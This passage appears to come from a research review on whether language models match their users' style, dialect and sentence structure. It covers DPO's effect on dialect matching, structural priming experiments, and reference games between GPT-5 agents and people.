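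Researchers wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and rewrote each in other varieties and registers without changing its content. A model scored 1 if its replies to the two versions differed in the relevant features as much as the requests did, and 0 if the replies didn't differ in those features at all. The score excluded text that a reply copied from the request.

In OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, the score for matching British spelling was 0.17 in the base model, 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after DPO, and it stayed at 0.06 after reinforcement learning. DPO lowered matching of informal language in all ten model series and matching of British spelling in nine. Comparisons before and after DPO are more reliable than those with base models because the prompts had the same format. The OLMo-2 base model scored 0.41 for matching informal language when the request was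 in chat format, but only 0.02 in another comparison in the paper, apparently because the format was different.

Matching of informal language also fell from base model to final release in all twelve other model families that Kou and colleagues tested. In Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, it fell from 0.043 to 0.007. Formal language was an exception, with the OLMo-2 model still scoring 0.14 for it after DPO, perhaps because a formal reply is close to how assistants already write.

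Five deployed chatbots showed a similar but less uniform pattern. They scored at most 0.053 for informal language and 0.009 for African American English, but between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling and between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. Replying in Pidgin may be more like answering a French question in French than matching someone's tone. Still, the chatbots did not use a single style for everyone.

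These low scores are compatible with the high coordination scores for ChatGPT because the two studies counted different things. Kou and colleagues counted features of dialect and register in newly written text, while Blevins counted ordinary function words and nouns, including any that ChatGPT had repeated from the user. A chatbot that answers "ur code is broken lol" with "Your code is broken because the loop never ends" matches the user's nouns but not the informal style.

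### What the lead of base models implies

Base models, which nobody trained to please users, reuse more of their partner's words than instruction-tuned models do and match more closely on several other measures. Training on human approval isn't necessary for style matching, and seems to reduce it in most respects. This counts against the idea that chatbots match their users mainly because developers rewarded them for it. The results support pattern continuation more than token copying, because repetition of proper nouns, one of the most direct signs of copying, increased with tuning.

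Base models reused significantly more tokens than people did in all three collections. This weighs against the objection that the models are only imitating the people in their training text, who did adjust to each other, because a model that did only that should match about as closely as people do. The excess may come from applying patterns learned from single-author documents to dialogue. But this evidence isn't decisive, because short replies and a preference for likely words could have produced part of the excess. Imitation could also explain the basic tendency to match even if something else explains the excess.

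Another objection is that a fixed house style may hide adjustment in instruction-tuned models. If an assistant always writes long, complete sentences, its LSM score with a terse user will be low even if it writes somewhat more briefly for that user. This objection applies less to the results of Kou and colleagues, who compared the same model's replies to two versions of a request. A habit that appears equally in both replies cancels out, and matching still fell during training. For informal language and spelling, the house style seems to have replaced most of the adjustment rather than just hiding it.

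The models could still adjust their style. When Kou and colleagues asked the OLMo-2 model to reply in the user's variety, it produced features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% without the request. A model that rarely matches its user's style by default may therefore still detect the user's variety, but answer in standard English because its training favoured that.

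Kou and colleagues also found some evidence that training made matching more selective while reducing it overall. They measured how DPO changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After adjusting for how likely each reply was before DPO, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singapore English in all ten series.

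The selectivity doesn't correspond to any obvious benefit to the user, and the finding has weaknesses. The preregistered analysis showed a clear effect in only two of the ten series. The study also compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so the kind of feature might matter more than the social standing of its speakers. The users' varieties appeared only in the wording of their requests, so a model could have learned the difference from wording alone.

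Preference training can increase matching when the data reward it. Kou and colleagues retrained a small OLMo model with added examples in which the preferred reply used the user's dialect. The model matched features absent from those examples more often only when the examples made up a third of the training data. In two released preference datasets, fewer than 1% of the prompts contained dialect features, so ordinary preference training rarely rewards models for matching them.

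## Whether matching survives without shared words

Token copying can only make a token more likely if that token is already in the context. If a reply resembles its partner's language without sharing any words with it, the resemblance must have another source. Researchers can test this using sentence structure, because two sentences can have similar structures with no words in common.

### Priming a sentence structure

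English speakers commonly describe a gift with either a double-object structure ("gave the boy a book") or a prepositional one ("gave a book to the boy"). People who have just encountered one of these structures tend to reuse it, even when describing a different event. Psycholinguists call this structural priming.

Researchers can measure it in a language model without asking the model to write anything. They put one sentence, the prime, before another, the target, and calculate the probability that the model gives to the target. The score compares that probability after a prime with the same structure and after a prime with the other structure:

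$$\text{PE}(X) = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

*T* is the target, *P* inside the brackets is the prime, and *X* and *Y* are the two structures. Suppose the target is "The teacher gave the book to the student". The matching prime could be "A girl bought a ball for a boy", and the non-matching one "A girl bought a boy a ball". If the target is twice as probable after the matching prime, the priming effect is log 2, or about 0.69. Neither prime shares a word with the target, not even an article or a preposition, so copying words from the prime can't explain the effect. If anything, copying "for" would make "to" less likely.

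Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) introduced this score in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, along with a large corpus of controlled sentence pairs. They tested GPT-2 Large and other models that are small by later standards. According to the summary in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024), priming built up over several primes, was stronger for recent ones, and increased when the two sentences shared words or had related meanings.

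Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair then tested GPT-2 Large again, along with a set of 7-billion-parameter models, some of them instruction-tuned. Their strictest condition contained 15,000 pairs with no shared words and no close association in meaning. Only 26% to 38% of the items, depending on the model, showed a positive effect for both structures. In most of the others, the effect was positive for one structure, usually the double object, and negative for the other. Human studies generally find positive effects for both.

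This share makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Suppose the double-object prime is a better lead-in to both targets for reasons unrelated to structure. This raises the score for the double-object target and lowers the score for the prepositional one. Adding the two scores cancels that advantage and leaves the change in the model's preference between the structures. If the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, their sum is 1, so the odds of the double-object target relative to the prepositional one are about 2.7 times as high after a double-object prime as after a prepositional prime. That item shows structural priming even though one of its scores is negative.

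Jumelet and colleagues found a related problem when they scored each word of the target separately. Both versions of the target begin with the same words, "The teacher gave the". If a prime changes the probability of those words, it therefore raises the measured priming effect for one structure and lowers it by the same amount for the other. When the researchers scored only the part from the next noun onwards, the negative correlation between the two structures' priming effects weakened from −0.76 to −0.52 in the chat version of Llama 2.

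The most consistent priming appeared one word later still, at "to" in "gave the book to" and at the second "the" in "gave the student the". These words begin the second half of each structure. Because this condition excluded shared words, a prime with "for" must have made "to" more likely. This is good evidence that the models carry over something more abstract than tokens, though the effect is small compared with the effect shared words can have.

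### What shared words add

In a regression on 30,000 items, Jumelet and colleagues found that word overlap predicted priming better than anything else they measured, especially when the two sentences shared a verb, a preposition or an article. In people, by contrast, psycholinguists have found that structural priming does not depend on repeated function words such as prepositions. The effect of shared prepositions complicates many priming results, since two prepositional sentences will often both contain "to". Unless researchers control for that, some of what they measure as structural priming will be copying of "to".

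The scores for individual words help separate the two. When the prime and target shared their nouns, the probability of those nouns rose and the rest of the sentence was unaffected, as expected from token copying. When the sentences shared a verb such as "gave", the later nouns also became more predictable, even though they differed from the prime's nouns. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that a double-object prime with the same verb leads the model to predict a person after "gave the", while a prepositional prime leads it to predict a thing. Repeating "gave" therefore strengthened a prediction about the kind of word that would follow, which copying a token can't do by itself.

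Style matching in conversation probably combines these effects in a similar way. If a user writes "can you send me the file", the reply "I'll send you the file" shares the verb, three other words and the double-object structure. A syntax score would count the structure as a match, but the shared verb may be much of the reason the structure was repeated.

### Why rarer structures prime more strongly

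Jumelet and colleagues also found stronger priming after surprising primes, meaning those the model had given a low probability. Priming was also stronger when a verb appeared in the structure it takes less often. People show the same tendency, known as the inverse frequency effect.

One theory explains human priming as learning from error. The listener expects one structure, hears the other, and adjusts future expectations in proportion to the surprise. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) therefore proposes using the effect to diagnose whether models do something equivalent when they learn from their context. Jumelet and colleagues mention that models may instead have learned the pattern from human writing, which already contains it.

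Whichever is right, copying alone has trouble explaining the effect, because the rule that induction heads follow doesn't give an unexpected sentence more weight than an expected one.

Pattern continuation, however, predicts the effect. In a made-up example, half of writers use the double-object structure in 10% of their sentences about giving, and the other half use it in 40%. The rest of those sentences are prepositional. Before seeing any of a writer's text, the best estimate for the double-object structure is 25%. After one double-object sentence, the writer probably belongs to the second group, and the estimate rises to 34%. After one prepositional sentence, the estimate for the prepositional structure rises only from 75% to 78%. The rarer structure shifts the estimate three times as far because it is stronger evidence about the writer's habits. A model that makes this adjustment predicts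 the text better.

### Priming across languages

Using a prime in another language removes most shared words. Dutch has close equivalents of both English structures, so "Het meisje gaf een boek aan de jongen" is built like "The girl gave a book to the boy". If the Dutch sentence makes the prepositional structure more probable in an English sentence about something else, the model must represent that structure in a form that both languages share.

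Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) concluded from such tests that multilingual models have representations of this kind (*Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*). Concept induction heads can carry a word's meaning from one language to another, but they wouldn't explain this result. "Gave the boy a book" and "gave a book to the boy" mean nearly the same thing, so copying the meaning wouldn't make a model favor either wording.

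In principle, cross-language priming is the cleanest evidence against token copying. But it resembles ordinary style matching less than the English experiments do, because a user and a chatbot normally write in the same language, which gives the chatbot plenty of words to copy.

### When models write their own sentences

A prime could raise the probability of a structure without changing what a model writes, if some third way of finishing the sentence remained much likelier. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, therefore had seven base models, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "The student sent the". In the main comparison, the opening words of the new sentence had no words in common with the prime. A trained classifier then sorted the completions by structure. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

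| Sentence before the opening words | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A sentence with the same structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |

Much of the increase occurs regardless of the prime's structure. Prepositional completions more than doubled even after a double-object prime, presumably because any sentence about giving something to someone makes another more likely. The effect of structure is the difference between the last two rows, which is 7.4 percentage points for prepositional completions and 4.7 for double-object ones. This effect was statistically significant in every model.

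The inverse frequency effect is less clear here. The rarer double-object structure rose more in proportion, roughly doubling, but the prepositional structure gained more percentage points. Pucci and colleagues suggest that when the models write freely, their general preference for prepositional sentences partly masks the effect.

Shared words can also return in this design because the model writes the end of the sentence. It could copy "to" from the prime and so produce a prepositional structure. Completions that matched the prime's structure shared more words with it. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model, double-object completions after double-object primes had 14% of their combined vocabulary in common with the prime, compared with 6% for other completions. The researchers can't say whether repeating the structure led the model to reuse words or the reverse. About 70% of the matching completions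 were longer than their primes, so most weren't just repeating the prime's sequence of nouns, verbs and prepositions. In one match with no shared words, Phi-2 completed "A professor gave a" with "paper to a student" after the prime "The prince saved the computer for the secretary".

When the new sentence began with the last person mentioned in the prime, double-object completions after double-object primes rose from 9% to 21% on average. Pucci and colleagues describe this as the effect of a coherent story, but acknowledge that it may come from the repeated noun. This comparison used only double-object primes, so it doesn't show how much repeating the noun would increase double-object completions after a prepositional prime.

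The classifier's errors are another reason for caution. It agreed with human labels on 86% to 90% of the generated sentences tested, but only half of the sentences it labelled prepositional in one model's output were prepositional. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample, prepositional completions were more common after unrelated prepositional primes than after neutral sentences in all three models examined, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Double-object completions were more common in one model and less common in two. With 100 sentences per condition, the sample was too small to detect a difference of a few points reliably, so it neither confirms nor refutes the larger result.

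Two other experiments also found that models match sentence structure. Kandra and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues in which ChatGPT and Vicuna, another chatbot, tended to complete a sentence with the structure of the one before it. In *Towards Human Cognition*, Xiao, Bennie and colleagues (2025) gave models that accept images a prime sentence and an unrelated picture to describe. The models' descriptions were closer in structure to the prime than descriptions written without one. The test compared syntax trees across 16 kinds of structure, so it was not limited to sentences about giving. But it did not exclude shared function words, and the printed scoring formula can give values above the paper's stated maximum of 1, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

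### The search for responsible heads

Researchers know more about which attention heads copy words than about which ones, if any, carry sentence structure from one sentence to the next. The closest study to addressing sentence structure, *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), was about repeated words. Ren and Wang asked 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters to classify nouns as living or non-living, and showed each noun four times with other nouns in between.

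Repetition made all seven base models more confident in the correct answer, and it helped as much after fifteen intervening nouns as after one. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models benefited less, and the benefit generally faded with distance. Two ended up less confident than they had started. When Ren and Wang disabled attention heads associated with retrieving earlier occurrences of a word, priming fell sharply only in the base models.

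This fits the finding that instruction-tuned models reuse fewer of their partner's tokens, and suggests that tuning may change how a model responds to repetition. But much of the effect came from the model's earlier answers, which were also in the context, rather than from the repeated noun. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, priming in the base models dropped to about 15% of its former size.

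Other heads track syntax. Earlier researchers identified four in GPT-2 that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. A head can follow a grammatical relation without influencing the output, so in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) intervene on such heads to test whether they affect the next word. They study syntax within a sentence. An equivalent test for priming would disable a set of heads and check whether structural priming disappeared while word copying survived, or the reverse. Without such a test, the evidence that structural matching has a separate source is only behavioural.

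### GPT-4o agents in conversation

Kandra and colleagues measured syntax over whole conversations rather than pairs of sentences. They created 17 agents from GPT-4o, each with its own instructions about language. One used fragmented sentences and sounded unsure, another spoke poetically and used many metaphors, and a third used short, emphatic sentences. Each pair of agents discussed what makes a day good, which produced 136 conversations. The researchers excluded 12 that ended in repeating loops.

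They divided each of the remaining 124 conversations into an early and a late half, discarding a small part in the middle so that immediate echoes would not count. A parser broke the sentences down into grammatical rules, such as one that forms a noun phrase from an article, an adjective and a noun. For a rule that an agent used in the late half, the researchers checked whether its partner had used the same rule in the early half, then did the same check with a speaker from a random, unrelated conversation. If agents adapt to their partners, they should match their partner more often than the unrelated speaker.

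Kandra and colleagues looked for matches only with the partner's earlier structures, so an agent would not count as matching merely for staying consistent with itself. They also excluded structures that were identical word for word. Their regression controlled for how common each rule was and how many different rules the earlier speaker had used, because both affect the chance of finding a match.

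Being in the same conversation raised the log-odds of a match by 0.198, so for a rule of average frequency, the odds that the partner had already used it were about 22% higher than for an unrelated speaker. The same analysis of 650 telephone conversations between people gave 0.228, or about 26%. The difference is smaller than the standard error of the GPT-4o estimate (0.056), so there is no sign that the model adapted less than people did. The comparison is approximate because linguists annotated the telephone transcripts by hand, while software parsed the model's text.

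The effect was weaker for common rules in both sets of conversations. Kandra and colleagues advise against reading this as another case of the inverse frequency effect, because their method records only whether a speaker used a rule at all. Almost everyone uses a very common rule at least once, so the method can't detect when an agent begins to use it more often.

Removing identical structures doesn't remove every shared word either. If one agent says "a good day" and the other later says "a good coffee", the two noun phrases differ in wording but share a structure, and "a good" could still have been copied. The experiment rules out the repetition of whole phrases more convincingly than the influence of single words, which the results of Jumelet and colleagues show can matter a great deal.

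### Fading personas

In a second analysis, Kandra and colleagues followed the process more closely in two of the agents. Agent 5 had instructions to sound smooth and reassuring, and agent 6 to sound analytical and precise. The researchers generated 520 conversations between them, discarded 14 that ended in loops, and cut the rest into sections of 200 words. For each section, they pooled all the conversations and measured the difference between the two agents' use of grammatical rules with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell throughout the conversation, most of all at the beginning.

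The agents may have been adapting to each other, or they may only have been losing their assigned styles. Each agent received its persona once, at the start of the context. As the conversation grew, those instructions made up less of the text, and both agents could have drifted back towards GPT-4o's usual way of writing. Suppose agent 5 begins by using some rule in 20% of its sentences and agent 6 in 40%, while GPT-4o's default is 30%. If both return to 30%, the difference between them disappears even if neither has responded to the other's writing.

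This reading seriously threatens the second analysis, because the divergence curve compares only these two agents with each other and has no baseline to show how their styles would have changed with a different partner. Kandra and colleagues could check this with the conversations they already have by comparing agent 5's late sections with agent 6's late sections from other conversations. If the agents adapted to the particular things their partners wrote, their late sections should be more alike within a conversation than across conversations.

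The first analysis holds up much better, because fading alone does not explain the 0.198. If personas fade, they fade in every conversation, so an agent's late sentences should become more like an unrelated speaker's as well as its partner's. The design also paired each persona with every other persona, apart from the twelve discarded conversations, so partners should have been no closer to GPT-4o's default on average than the speakers in the baseline.

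Differences in topic could still explain part of the matching. All the agents discussed the same question, but one pair may have ended up listing morning routines while another reflected on gratitude. Lists and reflections call for different syntax, and both agents in a pair would have used the syntax that suited their conversation. Kandra and colleagues note that word choice affects syntax to some extent, and that they could not say whether topic does too.

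### What pattern continuation already predicts

These experiments suggest that token copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation of style matching. Models favour a recently used sentence structure even when no words are shared, respond more strongly to unexpected structures, and appear to carry structure between languages. GPT-4o also adopted its partner's syntax in conversation after the researchers had removed identical phrases. Token copying is still a large part of the explanation, because shared words were the strongest predictor of priming, and a single repeated noun was associated with more than twice as many double-object completions.

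The remaining matching may come from a mechanism related to copying. One of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described attended to corresponding words in translations of the same sentence, so an induction head can match on something more general than a particular token. A head that found an earlier noun in the same grammatical role, and made the kind of word that followed it more likely, would produce structural priming by nearly the same steps as copying. This is a conjecture, but it means that evidence against token copying does not count against the broader explanation that the model is continuing patterns in its context.

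The priming experiments fit pattern continuation especially well because they involve no conversation partner. The model receives two sentences in a row, with nothing to indicate that one person wrote the first and another will read the second, and many of the models tested were base models. Whatever causes priming in those conditions doesn't require an addressee, and it presumably still operates when the same text comes from a user.

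Accommodation also predicts syntactic matching, at least where similar sentences would make a speaker easier to understand or more likeable. In the GPT-4o conversations, each agent had a partner to accommodate but received only its own persona, so it could learn about its partner only from the partner's wording. An agent that formed an impression of its partner would have had the same text as one that merely continued the transcript, and both could have produced the same rise in shared syntax.

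## Whether matching depends on the partner

Accommodation is directed at a particular person, while copying is a response to text regardless of who wrote it. If the partner changes but the text stays the same, accommodation should therefore change and copying should not. Researchers have rarely tested this with language models. They have more often studied how much two speakers' shared wording depends on their history together.

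### Labels that belong to a pair

Much of the evidence comes from a game that psychologists have long used to study how people agree on names for things. One player describes a picture and the other has to pick it out, and the same pictures come up repeatedly. The pictures are often tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces.

People begin with long descriptions and end with short labels. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, give the example of "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur", which later becomes "the dinosaur". The short label is a conceptual pact, like Brennan and Clark's "loafer". Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), who include Brennan, distinguish pacts from conventions in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. A pact is temporary and belongs to one conversation, whereas a convention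 is a word meaning that a whole language community knows. In their version of the game, which used pictures of baskets, one pair was calling a basket "scary rodent" by the third round, and a newcomer would have had little chance of knowing which basket they meant.

Descriptions get shorter because the players' shared history makes the extra words unnecessary. *From partners to populations* (2021) models a speaker who weighs how informative an expression is against the effort of producing it. At first, the speaker can't be sure that either half of a long description would work alone, so the long version is worth the effort. After the listener has understood it several times, each half has become about as informative as the whole, and the speaker switches to a shorter expression. But an expression agreed with one partner can slow down or confuse another, according to evidence cited in *A Dynamic-Semantics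 Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026).

A new partner would therefore show whether a speaker who keeps saying "the dinosaur" has a pact or is only copying. The speaker would go back to a fuller description if they had a pact, but would keep saying "the dinosaur" if they were only copying and the old conversation was still in view.

### Overlap without a shared history

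Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken games. In each round, one player saw 20 tangram pieces with the target highlighted and described it to the other, who saw the same pieces without the highlight. A correct guess earned a point and the players swapped roles, while a wrong guess cost two points and the round continued. The human pairs played 3,288 rounds and the agent pairs played 905.

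Agents can't click on a picture, so the researchers gave each piece a two-letter tag that the guessing agent could use to name its choice. The describing agent was not allowed to mention the tag, and the session ended as soon as it did. GPT-4o often gave the tags away in a pilot, which is one reason the researchers chose GPT-5. Both agents could see all earlier messages and pictures, so they could reuse a label.

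The agents usually succeeded, but they barely shortened their descriptions. The word counts below compare the first and second times a pair had to identify the same piece.

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Words in first description | 29 | 72 |
| Words in second description | 15 | 69 |

The number of turns people needed also fell as the game went on, from about five per round to about two. The agents needed about two throughout because their first descriptions were already detailed. The agents' success rate fell in later rounds, when they had the most history to draw on.

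The researchers then asked how much of each pair's shared wording depended on having played together. They built pseudo-dyads, pairs of speakers who had never talked to each other, by combining a round from one real pair with a round from another. Both rounds concerned the same target and came from points in their games no more than two rounds apart. Where possible, they also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Each speaker therefore had experience describing the target, but with a different partner. This produced 20 agent pseudo-dyads and 21 human pseudo-dyads.

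To measure overlap, Wang and colleagues removed function words and very common words, grouped near-equivalent expressions such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", and counted the turns that contained at least one expression the pair shared. Among people, about one turn in five contained a shared expression in real pairs, but hardly any did in assembled pairs (odds ratio 6.85). Among agents, about 98% of turns contained one in both kinds of pair, and the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.61).

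The overlap in the assembled agent pairs most likely comes from a default vocabulary that both agents already had, since they were copies of one model with the same instructions and the same pictures. If one tends to describe a piece as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", the other probably will too. The two agents never interacted, so the overlap can't come from accommodation or from copying each other.

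Agents in real pairs may still have copied from or adjusted to each other. The measure could hardly have detected it, because the agents' turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for people. Suppose each word in a message has a 6% chance of belonging to the pair's shared stock. A 59-word message then has a 97% chance of containing at least one such word, and a 7-word message has a 35% chance. If the speakers double their reuse to 12%, the chance rises to 59% for the short message but only to nearly 100% for the long one.

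That ceiling may hide a small effect. When the researchers counted how often shared expressions occurred, instead of whether a turn contained any, real agent pairs scored somewhat higher than assembled ones in the middle rounds. In Kandra and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agents, also copies of one model, matched their partners' syntax more closely than that of unrelated speakers. So a shared default explains most of the overlap in GPT-5's vocabulary, but it probably doesn't explain all matching between agents.

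The size of the human effect is uncertain too. The real human pairs played 78 rounds on average and the assembled ones had about 10, so the real pairs had many more rounds in which to build up shared expressions that later counted as matches. Real pairs had about 1.5 groups of shared expressions per ten rounds, compared with 0.5 in assembled pairs, which is still a clear gap but a smaller one than the odds ratio suggests.

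Even a large gap would not separate copying from accommodation, because assembling pairs removes both the partner and the partner's words. If GPT-5's overlap had collapsed in the assembled pairs, as it did for people, the agents might have been forming pacts or just repeating text from their own conversations. Both explanations require a shared history. The baseline tests whether matching depends on that history, and GPT-5's high overlap mostly did not depend on it.

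A default vocabulary also can't explain much of the matching between chatbots and their users, because users don't share the model's habits. When a chatbot writes "wifi box" after its user does, the phrase probably came from the user.

### Conventions between people and models

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested human, GPT-5 and mixed pairs on the same game. Partners took turns describing ten tangrams until each tangram had come up five times. After every guess, both partners learned which tangram was the target. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

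| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |

Descriptions of the same figure also became more alike from one block to the next. By the end, the overlap was 0.43 in human pairs, about twice as high in GPT-5 pairs, and 0.3 in mixed pairs.

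Jones and colleagues argue that the GPT-5 pairs' poor start shows they built conventions from the conversation rather than understanding each other from the outset. This is a fair point against the idea that shared defaults explain everything. Two copies of a model may favour the same words but disagree about which figure those words describe, and these agents evidently learned to agree on that during the game.

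The agents could learn to match descriptions to figures by copying alone. Suppose one agent describes a figure in 58 words, its partner picks the wrong one, and the feedback reveals the target. When the figure comes up again, the first agent can repeat its description and the second can look up which figure it belonged to. Neither has to track what information its partner has. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's attention may let it recall earlier descriptions without error, and that a model is under no natural pressure to keep its messages short.

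Copying explains the mixed pairs less well. People tended to compare a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 described the shapes it was made of. People often proposed a short label that GPT-5 did not adopt, even though the label was in its context. GPT-5's default way of describing shapes seems to have outweighed both its tendency to copy recent text and any tendency to adjust to its partner.

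Another result is weak evidence that GPT-5 treated human and AI partners differently. In most pairings, a description resembled the previous description of the same figure more closely if the previous one had led to a correct guess. The exception was GPT-5 describing figures to people, where a correct guess made no significant difference. But this analysis was exploratory, and people and GPT-5 write so differently that the text in GPT-5's context would also have depended on the partner.

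In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to compare figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further during the game. Descriptions in the mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved a little. But accuracy and overlap stayed well below the human level, and overlap was not significantly higher than with the original instructions. GPT-5 pairs given the same instructions used short labels and achieved very high accuracy and overlap.

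The instructions therefore removed the most obvious difference in style without giving people and GPT-5 a common set of labels. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see, and that forming conventions depends on the pair, not on either member alone. Participants couldn't reliably tell that the instructed GPT-5 was a model. Of those who played with it, 59% thought it was human, so they did no better than guessing.

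Zeng and colleagues found less favourable results for AI pairs. They had pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5.2 models, and mixed pairs match 12 baskets over four rounds, with one partner always describing and the other always choosing. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%, while AI pairs fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points per round.

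The AI pairs reused at least 60% of the words in their previous descriptions, a little more than people did, but this didn't make them more efficient. People usually confirmed a choice with "done" or "got it", but GPT-5.2 typically repeated the description in full, as in "the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles". That reply matches its partner almost perfectly on a measure of shared words, but the repetition doesn't help a partner who only needs to know that the basket is in place.

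The two studies may disagree partly because they used different reasoning settings. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning before each reply, while Jones and colleagues allowed GPT-5 a little. When Zeng and colleagues turned on low or medium reasoning, accuracy stayed above 90% in all four rounds, although they ran each condition at most twice. In equally small tests, pairs of GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. This fits the idea that two copies of a model benefit from sharing habits.

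### Training for success and brevity

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions for a human listener. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a base model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, play simulated games with a listener model. At each step, Gemma wrote four descriptions of the target picture. The researchers then trained it to prefer the shortest description the listener had understood over any that were longer or had failed.

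The trained model then played with new people. When the pictures were photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. It mostly reused words from its earlier descriptions and dropped those no longer needed. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, people responded 52% faster than they did to a model that hadn't adapted.

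The model learned to shorten its messages and keep them informative only when it was rewarded for both success and brevity. A model trained only for success became more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer during the game. One trained only for brevity wrote messages so uninformative that a simulated listener did little better than chance. The ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma did not shorten its messages and kept introducing new words.

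The training data contained no examples of people forming conventions, and the reward never compared a description with earlier ones. Shortening emerged because a brief description works only once the listener has some history with the speaker. This supports part of the functional claim by showing that rewarding a model for its effect on a listener can produce behaviour that looks cooperative. It also suggests why ordinary assistants don't shorten their descriptions in this way. Vaduguru and colleagues cite findings that training on human feedback tends to make replies longer.

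But the listeners in these games only clicked on pictures, so the model was shortening its own phrases rather than adopting someone else's. It may also have learned a general habit of dropping words from descriptions that have already worked. It would go back to full-length descriptions for a new listener, but only because the new game began without the old messages. None of these studies gave a model a new partner while keeping the previous conversation in its context.

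### Repeating oneself and repeating a partner

If only the text mattered, and not its source, a model should be as ready to repeat its own earlier turns as its partner's.

*Attribution and Alignment* (Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) examined this in the earlier models GPT-2, Meta's OPT, and Microsoft's dialogue model DialoGPT. The study used ten-turn excerpts from telephone conversations and from a task in which one person guides another along a route on a map. Each model read the first nine turns, with speaker labels, and wrote the tenth, which the researchers compared with the person's actual reply.

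People repeated their own single words more than their partner's. But for multi-word expressions that both speakers used, such as a phrase for a landmark on the map, people repeated their partner more than themselves, and were most likely to do so soon after hearing the expression. Researchers who counted only single words would have concluded that people mostly repeat themselves.

The models reproduced parts of this pattern, but not consistently. After further training on the telephone conversations, GPT-2 repeated its own side's expressions about as often as people did. After training on the map dialogues, it repeated its partner's expressions at close to the human rate. No model matched people on both kinds of repetition in both collections.

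Molnar and colleagues also estimated how much each earlier turn contributed to a model's predictions. Models trained on the telephone conversations gave more weight to recent turns, especially those of the other speaker, but the map dialogues showed no clear trend. So even these small models could treat the speakers differently. The larger models of Blevins and colleagues did too, since their replies stayed closer to the speaker they had replaced. Here too, the speaker labels are enough to explain the difference.

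### Telling a model who the user is

The addressee test is more direct because it keeps the user's message the same and changes only what the model is told about the user. People's matching does depend on who they think their partner is. For example, they reused a partner's words more when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person.

No published experiment appears to have varied the user's status while keeping their wording fixed, then measured how closely a language model's style matched the user's. The nearest studies either let the wording change along with the status or measure something other than style.

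In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) varied status by having six models hold conversations between unequal roles, such as principal and teacher or justice and lawyer, with each model playing both sides. For each of eight categories of function words, they measured how often speakers in each role used it when talking to someone in the same role. When the two roles talked to each other, a speaker counted as coordinating on a category if their rate was closer to the other role's usual rate than to their own role's.

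In the four open models, lower-status speakers coordinated slightly more than higher-status speakers, as accommodation theory usually predicts. The differences were at most 0.7 of a category out of eight, and none was statistically significant. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, lower-status speakers coordinated on 7.1 categories and higher-status speakers on 6.7. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 coordinated on about four categories, which is roughly what chance would produce.

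This null result is hard to interpret because of how the measure defines coordination. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of words when principals talk among themselves and 4% when teachers do. The midpoint is 2.5%, so a principal coordinates by going above it and a teacher by going below it. If both coordinate, the principal ends up using a larger share of pronouns than the teacher, which reverses the original difference. The Llama speakers averaged 7.1 and 6.7 categories out of eight, so they must have reversed the difference on nearly six in a typical conversation, which doesn't look like two people growing more alike. The wording also varied freely, so even a significant difference could have come from what each role talked about.

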